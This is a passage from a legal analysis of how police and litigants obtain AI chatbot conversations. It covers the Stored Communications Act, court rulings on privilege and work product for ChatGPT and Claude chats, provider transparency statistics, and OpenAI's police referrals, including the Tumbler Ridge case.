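Salgado and Pell's argument is stronger for remote computing. In 1986 the legislators were thinking of hospitals and businesses that sent their records to a distant computer for processing. The Act covers material that a service creates by processing what a customer has sent, which fairly describes ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI also sells processing as its service, unlike JetBlue, which processed its customers' data in order to sell seats.

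A remote computing service has to protect content only if it holds the content solely to provide storage or processing and is not authorized to access it for other purposes. Providers that use conversations to train future models or choose ads will have difficulty meeting these conditions.

A California appeals court applied the condition strictly in 2024. A man accused of murdering his brother wanted the brother's social media messages from Snap and Meta for his defense. The court held that the Act did not protect the messages, because both companies could use customers' content for their own business purposes. The California Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling, and the case was still listed as pending in July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby, urged the Supreme Court to hold that the Act applies even if a company can access stored messages for legitimate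 business reasons.

If the appeals court was right, a provider's privacy settings may affect users' legal protection as well as training. A ChatGPT user who has opted out of training would have a better claim to the Act's protection than one who has not, and a business customer with a strict contract would have a better claim still. Even the user who opted out might lose, since OpenAI can read her conversations to investigate abuse. It seems perverse for people to lose protection from outsiders because the company already uses their conversations for its own purposes, but the Act's wording suggests that result.

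Federal investigators have behaved as if the Act applies. In 2025 a Homeland Security Investigations agent in Portland, Maine, cited it in an application for a warrant to OpenAI. Pfefferkorn treats this as close to a concession by the government, but admits that the agent may have copied the paragraph from an older application about email. The agent also had a practical reason to cite the Act, which lets a judge in one state issue a warrant for records that a company holds in another. The FBI has used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI, but the court sealed the warrant, so its legal basis is unknown.

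### What Judge Corley decided

On December 3, 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in San Francisco, found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She was handling lawsuits in which victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, their families and the government of British Columbia accuse OpenAI of negligence. OpenAI wanted the shooter's conversations sealed, or kept out of the public court file.

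CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) gives the fullest account of the ruling. Corley held that OpenAI and its chief executive had not given the specific, compelling reasons the law requires for secrecy. She considered a "blanket" sealing request especially inappropriate because the press had already reported many of the conversations. OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the police had not asked for sealing and the province opposed it. In more than a month, nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in the conversations.

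She allowed narrow redactions, including for tactical advice on making weapons and explosives. The plaintiffs wanted possible sexual content involving a minor removed, but she refused to redact it because ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems are a central issue in the lawsuits.

Press accounts differ about how much the public would see. *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (The News International, 2026) reports that Corley ordered the records released with most redactions removed. According to CP24, she set December 8 for releasing the documents, except the conversations about weapons, and gave the parties 14 days to meet about a narrower proposal for sealing those conversations. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the plaintiffs were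 to file new complaints that day quoting the conversations at length, while the parties still had to argue over redactions to the complete logs. If Faisal is right, the public would at first see long excerpts rather than the whole record.

Corley held only that OpenAI, which had to justify keeping the conversations secret, had not shown that the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT. The plaintiffs evidently had the conversations already, so she was deciding what the public could read, not whether OpenAI could disclose them. Her ruling does not bind other judges, and another company could make a fuller argument to one of them. Still, OpenAI has more reason than almost anyone to know how the statute applies to its service, and its failure to persuade her will encourage lawyers who want chats from providers.

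The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI raises a similar doubt. The Act has no obvious exception that lets a provider give users' conversations to a party suing it. Yet OpenAI turned over 20 million conversations under a court order, and the Act does not appear in the reported reasons for that order.

### If the Act does not apply

A ruling that the Act does not cover AI assistants would matter most in civil cases. The husband's lawyer could then subpoena OpenAI for the conversation as well as the login times. OpenAI could object that the demand was too broad or that the lawyer should ask the woman first, but it could no longer argue that federal law forbids it to comply.

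The provider would also be freer to disclose conversations voluntarily. The Act generally forbids a covered company from voluntarily giving content to the police, an employer or a data broker. Without the Act, users would depend on the company's privacy policy, which it can change, and on regulators who penalize companies for breaking their promises. State laws on health data and European data protection law would still apply to some users.

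The Act's effect on police demands would depend on how courts apply the Fourth Amendment. If courts treat chats like the emails in *Warshak*, officers will need a warrant with or without the Act. If courts apply *Miller* instead, a subpoena may be enough, and the user's only other protection would be the provider's own policy. Because a company's access to a user's words weakens her case under both the Act and the Constitution, she could lose both protections.

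The government would also lose some advantages if the Act did not apply. Federal agents would generally have to seek a warrant from a judge in the district where the records are, which is inconvenient for agents who work elsewhere. They would also lose the Act's power to make a provider preserve an account for 90 days and its procedure for forbidding the provider to warn the user. Prosecutors may therefore prefer to accept that the Act applies, even though it requires them to get a warrant.

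### A warrant that began with a prompt

The 2025 warrant to OpenAI started with the text of ChatGPT prompts and answers, whereas most warrants start with a person. Homeland Security agents were trying to identify the administrator of several websites that distributed images of child sexual abuse. He told an undercover agent in an online chat that he used ChatGPT, and he repeated some of his prompts and the answers, including an exchange about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met a character from Star Trek.

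The agents did not know who the user was, so they asked for the records of whichever account had produced those exchanges. According to Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, they wanted the user's name, address, payment data and other conversations. OpenAI apparently complied by providing a spreadsheet, and the government later arrested a suspect. The Forbes journalist Thomas Brewster, who broke the story, called it the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI's user data, though others may have been under seal.

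Pfefferkorn thinks this warrant was properly limited. The agents had ample evidence against one person, and a false match was very unlikely because hardly anyone else could have typed the same prompt and received the same long answers.

A less distinctive prompt would be another matter. Police already use "reverse keyword" warrants to ask Google who searched for a particular phrase, and the Colorado case arose from one that sought everyone who had looked up the address of a house where an arsonist had killed five people. Pfefferkorn points out that a search for an address could come from an arsonist, but also from a party guest, a taxi driver or someone delivering pizza. The same problem would arise if detectives investigating a poisoning asked OpenAI for every user who had inquired how long a certain sedative takes to work. If only one user in a million had asked, the search would still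 return:

1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000 people.

Nearly all the people identified by a search of ChatGPT conversations would be innocent, and many would be patients or anxious relatives. The Iowa investigators who demanded the name of everyone who had borrowed books on witchcraft were at least limited to one library's readers. A ChatGPT search would also reach conversations in which people had explained why they were asking.

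The legal scholar Paul Ohm argues that the Stored Communications Act probably does not authorize such searches and that they likely violate the Fourth Amendment. On his reading, the Act could be extended to AI assistants without permitting searches across all their users. Many judges have nonetheless approved equivalent warrants for Google, and an officer can sometimes take a rejected application to another judge.

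OpenAI's policy offers a defense by requiring a demand to "unambiguously identify" the accounts it seeks. The 2025 warrant met that condition only loosely, because it identified an account by what its user had typed. It also suggested that OpenAI could search for a prompt across many users, although the company told the court in The New York Times's case that it could not search its stored conversations without first decompressing them. Both can be true if recent conversations are easier to search than old ones. How far back OpenAI can search, and how much work that takes, remains unclear.

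Google's experience suggests that an exceptional search can quickly become routine. After the company began complying with geofence warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them. An AI provider could similarly encrypt old conversations with a key that only the user holds, but it could then not check them for abuse or train on them.

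### What the providers promise

Because the law is unsettled, users depend heavily on what each company requires before it hands over their data. OpenAI requires a warrant for content, which according to Pfefferkorn has been standard among technology companies since *Warshak*. xAI's policy is vaguer. The company asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant" but does not promise to require a warrant for content. The FBI got a warrant for the Grok prompts, but the policy would not necessarily stop investigators from trying a subpoena in another case.

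Anthropic, like OpenAI, promises to tell users about most government demands, and it says it challenges or rejects requests that are too broad or too vague. Notice matters because users cannot contest a demand they don't know about. However, a court can forbid the company to tell the user. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI has ever fought such an order, or would go to court on behalf of a user who doesn't know about the demand. The Connecticut librarians did both when they fought the FBI over their patrons' records.

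OpenAI's procedure for civil subpoenas gives users some protection. The company accepts subpoenas only from two California courts, or from elsewhere once a California court has processed them. Lawyers must serve them on its registered agent, not by email, and should identify the account, for instance by its email address. OpenAI warns that a name, telephone number or internet address may not be enough to find an account. Asking for the email address protects people less from their families than from strangers, because a spouse will usually know it.

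OpenAI promises to notify the user before it discloses anything in a civil case, "where legally possible and appropriate". The word "appropriate" leaves the company considerable discretion. A library covered by New York's statute cannot choose whether to keep borrowing records confidential, although it too must obey a valid subpoena.

### How many demands there are

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of the government demands they receive.

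| Provider | Period | Non-content requests | Content requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 |
| OpenAI | July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 |
| OpenAI | January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 |
| Anthropic | July to December 2025 | 20 | 2 |

OpenAI's content requests grew nearly sixfold in the first year and then almost doubled in six months. Over the whole period of 18 months they increased by a factor of:

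146 ÷ 13 ≈ 11.

That is a doubling about every five months. Non-content requests grew at almost the same rate. Emergency requests rose from one to ten and then to 28.

Much of the increase reflects the growth of ChatGPT itself, which had roughly 300 million weekly users at the end of 2024, 800 million in late 2025 and about a billion in 2026. Dividing users by content requests gives:

- 300 million ÷ 13 ≈ one request for every 23 million users in the second half of 2024
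- 800 million ÷ 75 ≈ one for every 11 million in the second half of 2025
- 1 billion ÷ 146 ≈ one for every 7 million in the first half of 2026

The number of requests rose elevenfold, but the rate per user rose only a little more than threefold. These figures are rough because ChatGPT's audience grew during each period. They still show that an ordinary user is very unlikely to be the subject of a warrant to OpenAI, and that police requests are growing faster than the number of users.

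OpenAI usually disclosed something in response. In the second half of 2024 it gave data in ten of the 13 content cases, and a year later in 62 of 75. Those 62 disclosures in 2025 covered only 84 accounts, according to OpenAI. If each disclosure involved at least one account, no single demand can have yielded content from more than:

84 − 61 = 23 accounts.

OpenAI evidently did not hand over hundreds of people's conversations in response to one broad search that year. The same calculation is not yet possible for 2026, because the company's summary for the first half of the year gives only the number of requests.

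The counts exclude national security demands, which OpenAI must report separately and in wide bands. For the second half of 2025, it reported 0 to 249 demands affecting 0 to 249 accounts, so the true number could be zero or several times the number of ordinary content disclosures. The counts also exclude civil subpoenas, OpenAI's own reports to the police, and conversations that investigators obtain from a user's employer or from another company's app. Also excluded are the 20 million conversations, with names removed, that OpenAI gave to the newspapers and authors suing it, far more than it disclosed to the police.

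### Why the police may not need the provider

These figures exclude searches of users' own phones, which produced many of the transcripts in the dozen court cases that The Washington Post found.

OpenAI disclosed content in 62 cases in the second half of 2025, five times as many as the Post found over two years across all chatbots. Most of those disclosures must have left no trace that reporters could find, perhaps because the court file was sealed, the investigation was still under way, or the police never charged anyone. Cases that begin with an arrest and a confiscated phone are easier to spot, so the Post's findings don't establish that police prefer phones to warrants.

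The third-party doctrine does not apply to a search of a phone, because its owner has not given the device to a company. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search a phone, even one they have taken from a person under arrest. People often give up this protection, as the Missouri man and the vandalism suspect in the Post's cases did.

A warrant for a phone also gives the user no time to object, whereas a provider that receives a demand for her records may warn her and can contest it. But the ChatGPT app shows only the conversations she has kept. An officer searching the phone would not see one she deleted last week, but OpenAI might still have a copy that police could get with a warrant.

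## Claims of legal privilege for AI conversations, 2025 to 2026

A user who can't stop the police or an opponent from obtaining her conversations may still try to keep them out of a case by claiming a privilege. On June 5, 2025, about three weeks after a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted ChatGPT conversations, Sam Altman wrote that "something like 'AI privilege'" might be needed. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, by the law professors Andrea Roth and Rebecca Wexler, quotes his opinion that "talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". In July, on the comedian Theo Von's podcast, Altman said that young people in particular used ChatGPT as a therapist, and that a court could require OpenAI to produce those conversations.

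A privilege would benefit OpenAI. Litigants would have less reason to demand conversations from it, users might confide more, and it would have had a better argument against giving 20 million conversations to The New York Times. In that case, OpenAI argued in November 2025 that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, according to Bloomberg Law. A privilege would restrict the company little, because it limits what courts can compel and would not stop OpenAI from reading conversations, training on them or using them to choose ads. Altman's proposal left out the duty of confidentiality that lawyers and doctors also owe their clients and patients. Users could still benefit from a privilege, even if OpenAI wants one for its own reasons.

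### Thirty-one documents made with Claude

Prosecutors in New York charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. When FBI agents arrested him in November 2025, they searched his home under a warrant and seized papers and electronic devices. His lawyers said the seized material included about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude. The government therefore got the conversations without requesting them from Anthropic.

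Heppner had made the documents that year, after he received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of an investigation. They outlined what he might argue about the facts and the law. He had typed some things he had learned from his lawyers into Claude, and he later shared the results with them, but the lawyers had not told him to use it. Prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until a judge ruled.

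In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for the government, rejecting a claim of attorney-client privilege for conversations with Claude. The privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff considered that enough to defeat the claim. In response to some commentators' argument that a chatbot is only software, like a word processor, he said that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either. He also quoted the law professor Ira Robbins, who wrote that recognized privileges require "a trusting human relationship", for instance with a licensed professional who is subject to discipline.

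Rakoff also found that the conversations were not confidential, relying on Anthropic's privacy policy of February 2025. The policy said that Anthropic collected users' prompts and Claude's answers, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators, even without a subpoena. He also cited the January 2026 ruling in The New York Times's case, in which Judge Stein had given little weight to the privacy of conversations that users had voluntarily disclosed to OpenAI. Stein's ruling concerned a de-identified sample under a protective order, while Rakoff applied the same reasoning to a named defendant whose notes prosecutors wanted to read.

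Rakoff's account of the policy was also incomplete. Until August 2025, Anthropic did not train on most chats by default, and Rakoff did not consider which settings Heppner had chosen. Still, the clause on disclosure applied to everyone and would probably have been enough to support his argument.

Rakoff thought whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice was a closer question. He wrote that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might have counted as something like a lawyer's agent. Because Heppner acted on his own, the question was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself. Prosecutors had asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, and it replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. Claude's reply is weak evidence of what Heppner wanted, since plenty of people ask a chatbot for legal advice and ignore the disclaimer.

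Giving the documents to his lawyers afterward did not help, because a client can't make an existing document privileged by sending it to a lawyer. Rakoff added in a footnote that Heppner had waived the privilege in any privileged information he had typed into Claude. This may be the most dangerous part of the opinion for ordinary clients, many of whom have probably pasted a lawyer's email into a chatbot to ask what it meant.

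Heppner also claimed that the documents were work product, the material that people prepare for a lawsuit or trial. Rakoff read the doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking. Heppner's lawyers conceded that he had made the documents on his own initiative and that they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time, although they later affected it. Rakoff disagreed with a magistrate judge in the same court who had held in 2021 that a party's own preparations can qualify without a lawyer's direction.

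### The warrant for Richard Kim's conversations

Heppner's lawyers could argue only about documents the FBI already had, but Richard Kim, another defendant in the same Manhattan court, tried to stop OpenAI from handing over his conversations. Prosecutors had accused Kim, the former chief executive of Zero Edge, of misleading investors and misappropriating their money.

On June 15, 2026, Kim's lawyers asked the court to quash the government's subpoena to OpenAI. They argued that it was too broad, covered the wrong dates and would expose their work product and the substance of his conversations with them (Lee, 2026, *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*). Judge Lorna Schofield ordered OpenAI not to respond until she ruled on the motion, which the court denied on June 22.

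Lee's headline calls the demand a subpoena, but Schofield's order called it a warrant. Roth and Wexler cite the Kim order to illustrate the rule that privilege does not prevent the government from seizing material under a valid warrant. Privilege can still limit what investigators may read afterward. A separate team of government lawyers, or an outsider appointed by the judge, first removes any privileged material. Kim's defeat therefore leaves open whether any of his conversations were privileged. It also means that OpenAI's promise to notify users may be of little use to someone whose only objection to a warrant is privilege.

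### Civil litigants who kept their chats

On February 10, 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision from the bench, Anthony Patti, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, reached a different one in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc* (2026). Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco without a lawyer, and the company wanted everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Patti denied the request, finding that it came too late, that the material was barely relevant if at all, and that it was Warner's work product in any case.

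Gilbarco argued that she had waived work-product protection by using ChatGPT. Patti replied that a party waives it only by disclosing material to an adversary, or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. He called ChatGPT and similar programs "tools, not persons", even if the provider might have staff in the background. He also told Gilbarco that its "preoccupation" with her use of AI "needs to abate". Because he had already rejected the request as late, his reasoning about ChatGPT was an alternative ground, and other judges may give it less weight.

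Archie Morgan, also without a lawyer, was suing his former employer, V2X, in Colorado for discrimination. V2X asked which AI tool he was using because it feared he had entered its confidential documents into one. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell held that the work-product rule covered his use of AI but not the tool's name, since he could not explain how the name would reveal his strategy. She also barred him from entering V2X's confidential information into ordinary versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar tools.

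She used the comparison with Gmail that OpenAI had made unsuccessfully in The New York Times's case. She reasoned that nearly every electronic message passes through some company's systems, and that people don't lose all their privacy by using them. She thought the case for privacy was arguably stronger for AI assistants than for email, because companies design assistants to draw people out and the assistants simulate empathy. She cited the Stanford audit of AI companies' privacy policies for this point. A judge who agreed with Rakoff could cite the same audit for its finding that providers train on users' chats by default.

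Morgan keeps his work-product protection unless V2X is likely to see what he wrote, whereas V2X can object if any outsider sees its confidential information. This difference helps explain why consumer chatbots are trusted with Morgan's strategy but not with V2X's documents, although there is some tension between the two positions.

In a New York business dispute, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for the records of John Recchio, a former company president representing himself. They wanted the prompts, uploads and answers behind his court filings, and everything in his account that mentioned them or the case. Justice Rhonda Fischer of the Nassau County Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name, quashed the subpoena on June 4 in *Assini v Hayward* (2026). New York conditionally protects material prepared solely for litigation, and Fischer adopted Dominguez Braswell's reasoning in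 a few paragraphs.

Fischer did not mention the Stored Communications Act, which might have barred OpenAI from complying anyway. She also warned Recchio that his use of AI was delaying the case and that he could face sanctions if he ignored the court's rules on AI use. The plaintiffs intend to appeal, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

A day before Fischer's ruling, a Texas business court protected the ChatGPT conversations of a party who did have a lawyer. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) describes the case, in which a principal of Tate Group Automotive had used ChatGPT for the lawsuit. Texas defines work product to include what a party prepares or thinks in anticipation of litigation. The judge made the company disclose which case documents it had shared with ChatGPT, but did not make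 it hand over the chats.

### Why the results differ

| User | Case | Had a lawyer? | How the other side sought the record | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heppner | Criminal | Yes | Search of his home | No protection |
| Kim | Criminal | Yes | Warrant to OpenAI | Warrant upheld |
| Warner | Civil | No | Discovery request to her | Protected |
| Morgan | Civil | No | Request for the tool's name | Use of AI protected, name disclosed |
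| Recchio | Civil | No | Subpoena to OpenAI | Protected |
| Tate Group's principal | Civil | Yes | Discovery | Chats protected, shared documents disclosed |

All the civil users won at least in part, and the criminal defendants lost. Dominguez Braswell gave this as one reason not to follow Rakoff. The federal civil rule protects material prepared "by or for another party or its representative", so its wording doesn't require a lawyer. The federal judiciary's advisory committee on the civil rules widened the rule in 1970 to cover work by non-lawyers, after some courts had limited it to lawyers' work.

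But the federal criminal rules also protect documents "made by the defendant". When Heppner's lawyers pointed this out, Rakoff replied that the rule restricts only what a defendant must hand over in discovery, and the FBI had seized these documents under a warrant. Civil litigants can't get search warrants, so much of the difference between criminal and civil cases comes from how the other side obtains the documents.

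Having no lawyer helps because Rakoff's version of the doctrine protects a lawyer's thinking, and a person who represents herself does a lawyer's job. Even a judge who agreed with him could therefore protect her notes. The Texas ruling shows that a party with a lawyer can win too, at least under that state's rule. A federal court in Texas might have decided the same dispute the other way, because the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court above it, held in 1981 that work product doesn't include what clients prepare themselves.

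Courts disagreed about the same question before people used chatbots. Roth and Wexler cite a 2017 case in which a federal judge in Alabama refused to protect notes that a defendant had emailed to himself about what he wanted to discuss with his lawyers. Heppner might well have lost even if he had written in a notebook instead of using a chatbot.

Whether an assistant is a tool or a third party matters less to these results than commentators suggest. Rakoff rejected the work-product claim because no lawyer had prepared or directed the documents, and he relied on Anthropic's privacy policy only in rejecting attorney-client privilege. He did not decide whether using a public AI tool waives work-product protection, though Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes a split on that question. A client can lose attorney-client privilege by sharing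 the communication with almost any outsider, but work product generally stays protected unless an adversary is likely to get it, so a judge could accept Rakoff's view of the policy and still protect Warner's chats.

All the civil rulings come from trial-level judges, and none binds another court. Roth and Wexler consider Dominguez Braswell's ruling on work product arguably unnecessary to her decision, because V2X had asked only for the tool's name. An opponent can overcome a party's work-product protection by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get its equivalent.

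The protection also does not cover AI work that produces evidence for trial. In May 2026 a magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered the Conservation Law Foundation, which was suing Shell, to disclose the prompts its expert witness had used to narrow down the documents behind her report. The order was on hold in July, according to Spencer Fane. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), a federal district judge had held by December 2 that prompts an expert's team used to select her documents were part of the basis for her opinions, and nobody in that case had kept a complete record of them.

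### The woman's conversation in the custody case

None of these rulings would help the woman who told ChatGPT about her drinking very much. She was not preparing for a lawsuit, so her words are not work product, and she was not seeking advice from a lawyer. To keep the conversation out of the custody case, she would need something like a therapist's or doctor's privilege.

The rulings that lawyers have followed most closely concern legal preparation. The *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools*, which the law firm Crowell & Moring published in April 2026, listed only Heppner, Warner and Morgan. It covers legal privilege, so it might not include a decision about therapy. The federal privilege from Jaffee v. Redmond is unlikely to support a claim, because it requires a licensed therapist. A custody case would normally come under state law, where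 the privilege usually depends on a statute defining whose patients it protects.

Judges or legislatures could create a new privilege for AI conversations. Roth and Wexler point out that federal judges may recognize new privileges, as the Supreme Court did in Jaffee, if the interests at stake outweigh the need for evidence, and that many state judges can do the same. Legislators would have to define which conversations count, since a single chat may contain both routine requests and sensitive disclosures. They would also have to decide whether the privilege should yield when a user threatens someone. Federal appeals courts still disagree on that question for human therapists.

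What someone tells a real therapist may not stay private in a lawsuit either. In the order that protected Warner's ChatGPT conversations, Patti required Warner to sign releases for the records of two therapists and a doctor. Warner said she had already signed such releases for her previous lawyer, so privilege was hardly contested. Still, the company she was suing got her therapists' files but not her chats, which were protected because she had used them to prepare her case, not because they were personal.

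### Does existing law already protect some conversations?

Roth and Wexler think that much of the debate about a new AI privilege overlooks attorney-client privilege, which has long extended to some people who are not lawyers. In United States v. Kovel, a 1961 case about an accountant, a federal appeals court held that bringing in an outsider does not destroy the privilege if the outsider is "necessary, or at least highly useful" to the consultation between client and lawyer. The court saw no significant difference between an interpreter the lawyer hires and one the client brings. Roth and Wexler therefore think Rakoff was mistaken to focus on whether Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude.

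Under Roth and Wexler's approach, a client would have to show that a conversation with an AI assistant was necessary to get legal help from her lawyer. For example, she might have used it to put a confused history in order or to phrase an idea so that the lawyer would understand it. The lawyer could submit a sworn statement to support her. Asking for a second opinion after hearing from the lawyer would not usually qualify. Roth and Wexler concede that Heppner might have lost under their test too.

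They also reject the argument of some of Rakoff's critics that Claude is simply a tool like Google Docs. People use a document program to record their own thoughts, but they use an assistant to get expertise they lack, which makes it more like a consultant. If every confidential chat about a legal problem counted as note-taking, the privilege would cover many idle questions.

The weak point in Roth and Wexler's argument is its reading of the word "necessary". Courts have usually applied the word to accountants and interpreters, who can do something the lawyer can't. Roth and Wexler want it to cover help for clients whose lawyers are too busy, such as overworked public defenders. They argue that a lawyer with unlimited time could have learned accounting or Farsi, so the older cases were also about a shortage of time. This is ingenious, but one federal appeals court has said that the outsider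 must be "nearly indispensable" and that convenience is not enough, and many judges would probably consider a chatbot merely convenient.

Roth and Wexler's approach also doesn't extend attorney-client privilege to someone who has no lawyer, because there is no consultation for the assistant to help with. That person would have to rely on work-product protection, where their reading of the rules is much stronger. The text of the civil rule and the rulings for Warner, Morgan and Recchio support that reading.

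In his November 2025 article *Against an AI Privilege*, Robbins argued against any special privilege for AI. Rakoff borrowed his central point, that privileges protect relationships with people who owe duties and can be punished for breaching them. Robbins also objected on practical grounds that people use assistants for many purposes, often within one conversation, and that courts could not sort these out afterward at the scale of the internet. Like Rakoff, he would leave open the possibility of privilege when a lawyer uses or directs the AI.

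The practical objection is serious for a blanket privilege but less so for Roth and Wexler's version, which requires the user to prove that a particular exchange qualifies. Judges already separate privileged emails from ordinary ones, and chats are no harder to read. Robbins's point about relationships is more difficult to answer. A lawyer's legal research on Westlaw can be privileged even though nobody has a trusting relationship with a database, but that example still involves a lawyer.

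### Wigmore's four conditions

Judges still use a test for privileges that the American scholar John Henry Wigmore proposed in the early twentieth century. People must have communicated in the expectation that nobody would disclose what they said. Confidentiality must be essential to the relationship, and the community must think the relationship worth fostering. Disclosure must also harm the relationship more than it helps the court decide the case correctly. The test is demanding enough that Wigmore himself thought the doctor-patient privilege failed it.

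Canadian judges apply these conditions case by case. In M.(A.) v. Ryan (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada used them to uphold partial protection for the records of a woman's sessions with her psychiatrist. A Canadian user could therefore ask a judge to apply the same conditions to a ChatGPT conversation without waiting for a statute.

Many users probably expect their conversations to be confidential. An outline on the website of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces cites a survey in which 56 percent of people had asked chatbots for legal advice and half of AI users did not know that lawyers could subpoena their ChatGPT conversations. Rakoff would say that the privacy policy makes that expectation unreasonable. But the law protects a client who confides in an impostor she reasonably believes is a lawyer, and Roth and Wexler argue that it does not require clients to study the technical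 fine print of an online service. The expectation is easiest to defend for someone who has opted out of training or whose employer has a strict contract, and hardest for someone who has read OpenAI's advice not to enter anything she would not want a reviewer to see.

Most conversations with an assistant probably don't depend on confidentiality. More than a billion people use ChatGPT without any privilege, and Justice Scalia objected in Jaffee that many patients had likewise seen therapists before a privilege existed. Some ChatGPT users would say less if they knew the law, but a person who wants a cover letter would still ask for one. It is much easier to show that confidentiality is necessary for a defendant without a lawyer who uses an assistant to prepare for trial. He can't get useful help unless he types in the facts that hurt him, and prosecutors who could read them would know his whole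 defense in advance.

Robbins is most persuasive on whether the relationship is worth fostering. Society encourages people to confide in lawyers and therapists partly because it licenses these professionals and can discipline them. An AI provider has no such license, and it may use the conversation to choose an ad. Judging by the Pew Research Center's survey, the public doesn't obviously favor chatbots as confidants either. The answer is different for legal help. Roth and Wexler describe public defenders who have risked jail for contempt by refusing more cases, and defendants who face minor charges with no lawyer at all. A community that doesn't provide lawyers for such defendants has good reason to let them prepare with whatever help they have.

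The last condition, the balance between harm and benefit, counts most heavily against Altman's proposal. Justice Stevens argued in Jaffee that without a privilege, patients would never make the damaging admissions. That argument does not apply to users of AI assistants, who make such admissions without a privilege. Roth and Wexler mention the suspect in a Florida killing who asked ChatGPT how to conceal the crime, and they think such prompts should stay available to prosecutors. A privilege for all conversations would keep existing evidence out of court, though there may be less such evidence once more people learn that courts can obtain their chats.

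An AI privilege could also protect the provider. Attorney-client privilege survives the client's death, and if an AI privilege did too, OpenAI might try to use it to withhold a dead attacker's conversations from victims' families who were suing the company. A privilege limited to preparing one's own case would carry much less of this risk. It would exclude conversations from before anyone expected a lawsuit, and the crime-fraud exception would still let courts see the rest if the user had sought help with a crime.

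## Reporting users to the police, 2025 to 2026

A privilege would not stop a provider from reporting users to the police on its own initiative, as OpenAI did more than 200 times in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the company published that figure on October 30. Two months earlier, OpenAI had refused to give reporters any number.

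Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI did not break the figure down or publish an earlier one for comparison, and that its regular reports begin only in early 2027. As a rough comparison, government requests for the content of users' conversations averaged about 73 a quarter in the first half of 2026. OpenAI now apparently reports users to the police more often than governments ask it for conversations, although governments ask for names and login times even more often.

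### From flag to referral

If a human reviewer sees signs of serious real-world harm in a flagged conversation, OpenAI passes the case to investigators, who assess the risk against structured criteria and can consult mental health and behavioral experts. The company notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In ordinary usage, a threat is imminent if the person may carry it out soon, and credible if the person seems to mean it and be able to carry it out. For example, a prisoner's written threat to shoot his former landlord when he is released in 2031 may be credible but is not imminent.

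OpenAI first described these referrals publicly in August 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most*, a post about users in distress. OpenAI said that a small team reviewed the conversations of people planning to harm others, and that it "may refer" imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. The company did not refer cases of self-harm, because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". A conversation about killing someone else is just as private, so the better reason for the distinction is that a third person is in danger. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that many users were angry to learn that OpenAI scanned their chats for the police at all.

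The policy soon became broader. In September 2025 Altman wrote that if a user under 18 was considering suicide, OpenAI would try to reach the parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not and harm was imminent. By April 2026 the company had replaced "may refer" with a statement that it notifies the police. It had also stopped expecting users to state the target, means and timing of an attack, since dangerous people may not mention all three.

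Users can appeal a ban, but an appeal is little help against a police referral, because officers may arrive before the user knows about the referral.

Other providers have made weaker commitments. Anthropic's policy allows it to disclose limited information to prevent serious harm, and Google's general policy on government requests allows similar disclosures when someone may die or be seriously injured. Both companies decide for themselves whether to disclose, and neither appears to have published how many referrals it has made.

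### The account OpenAI did not report

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the later lawsuits, as reported in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations. Some of them saw signs of an imminent risk to others and recommended telling the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to The Next Web (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company. It has disputed the plaintiffs' claims about who decided not to tell the police, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026).

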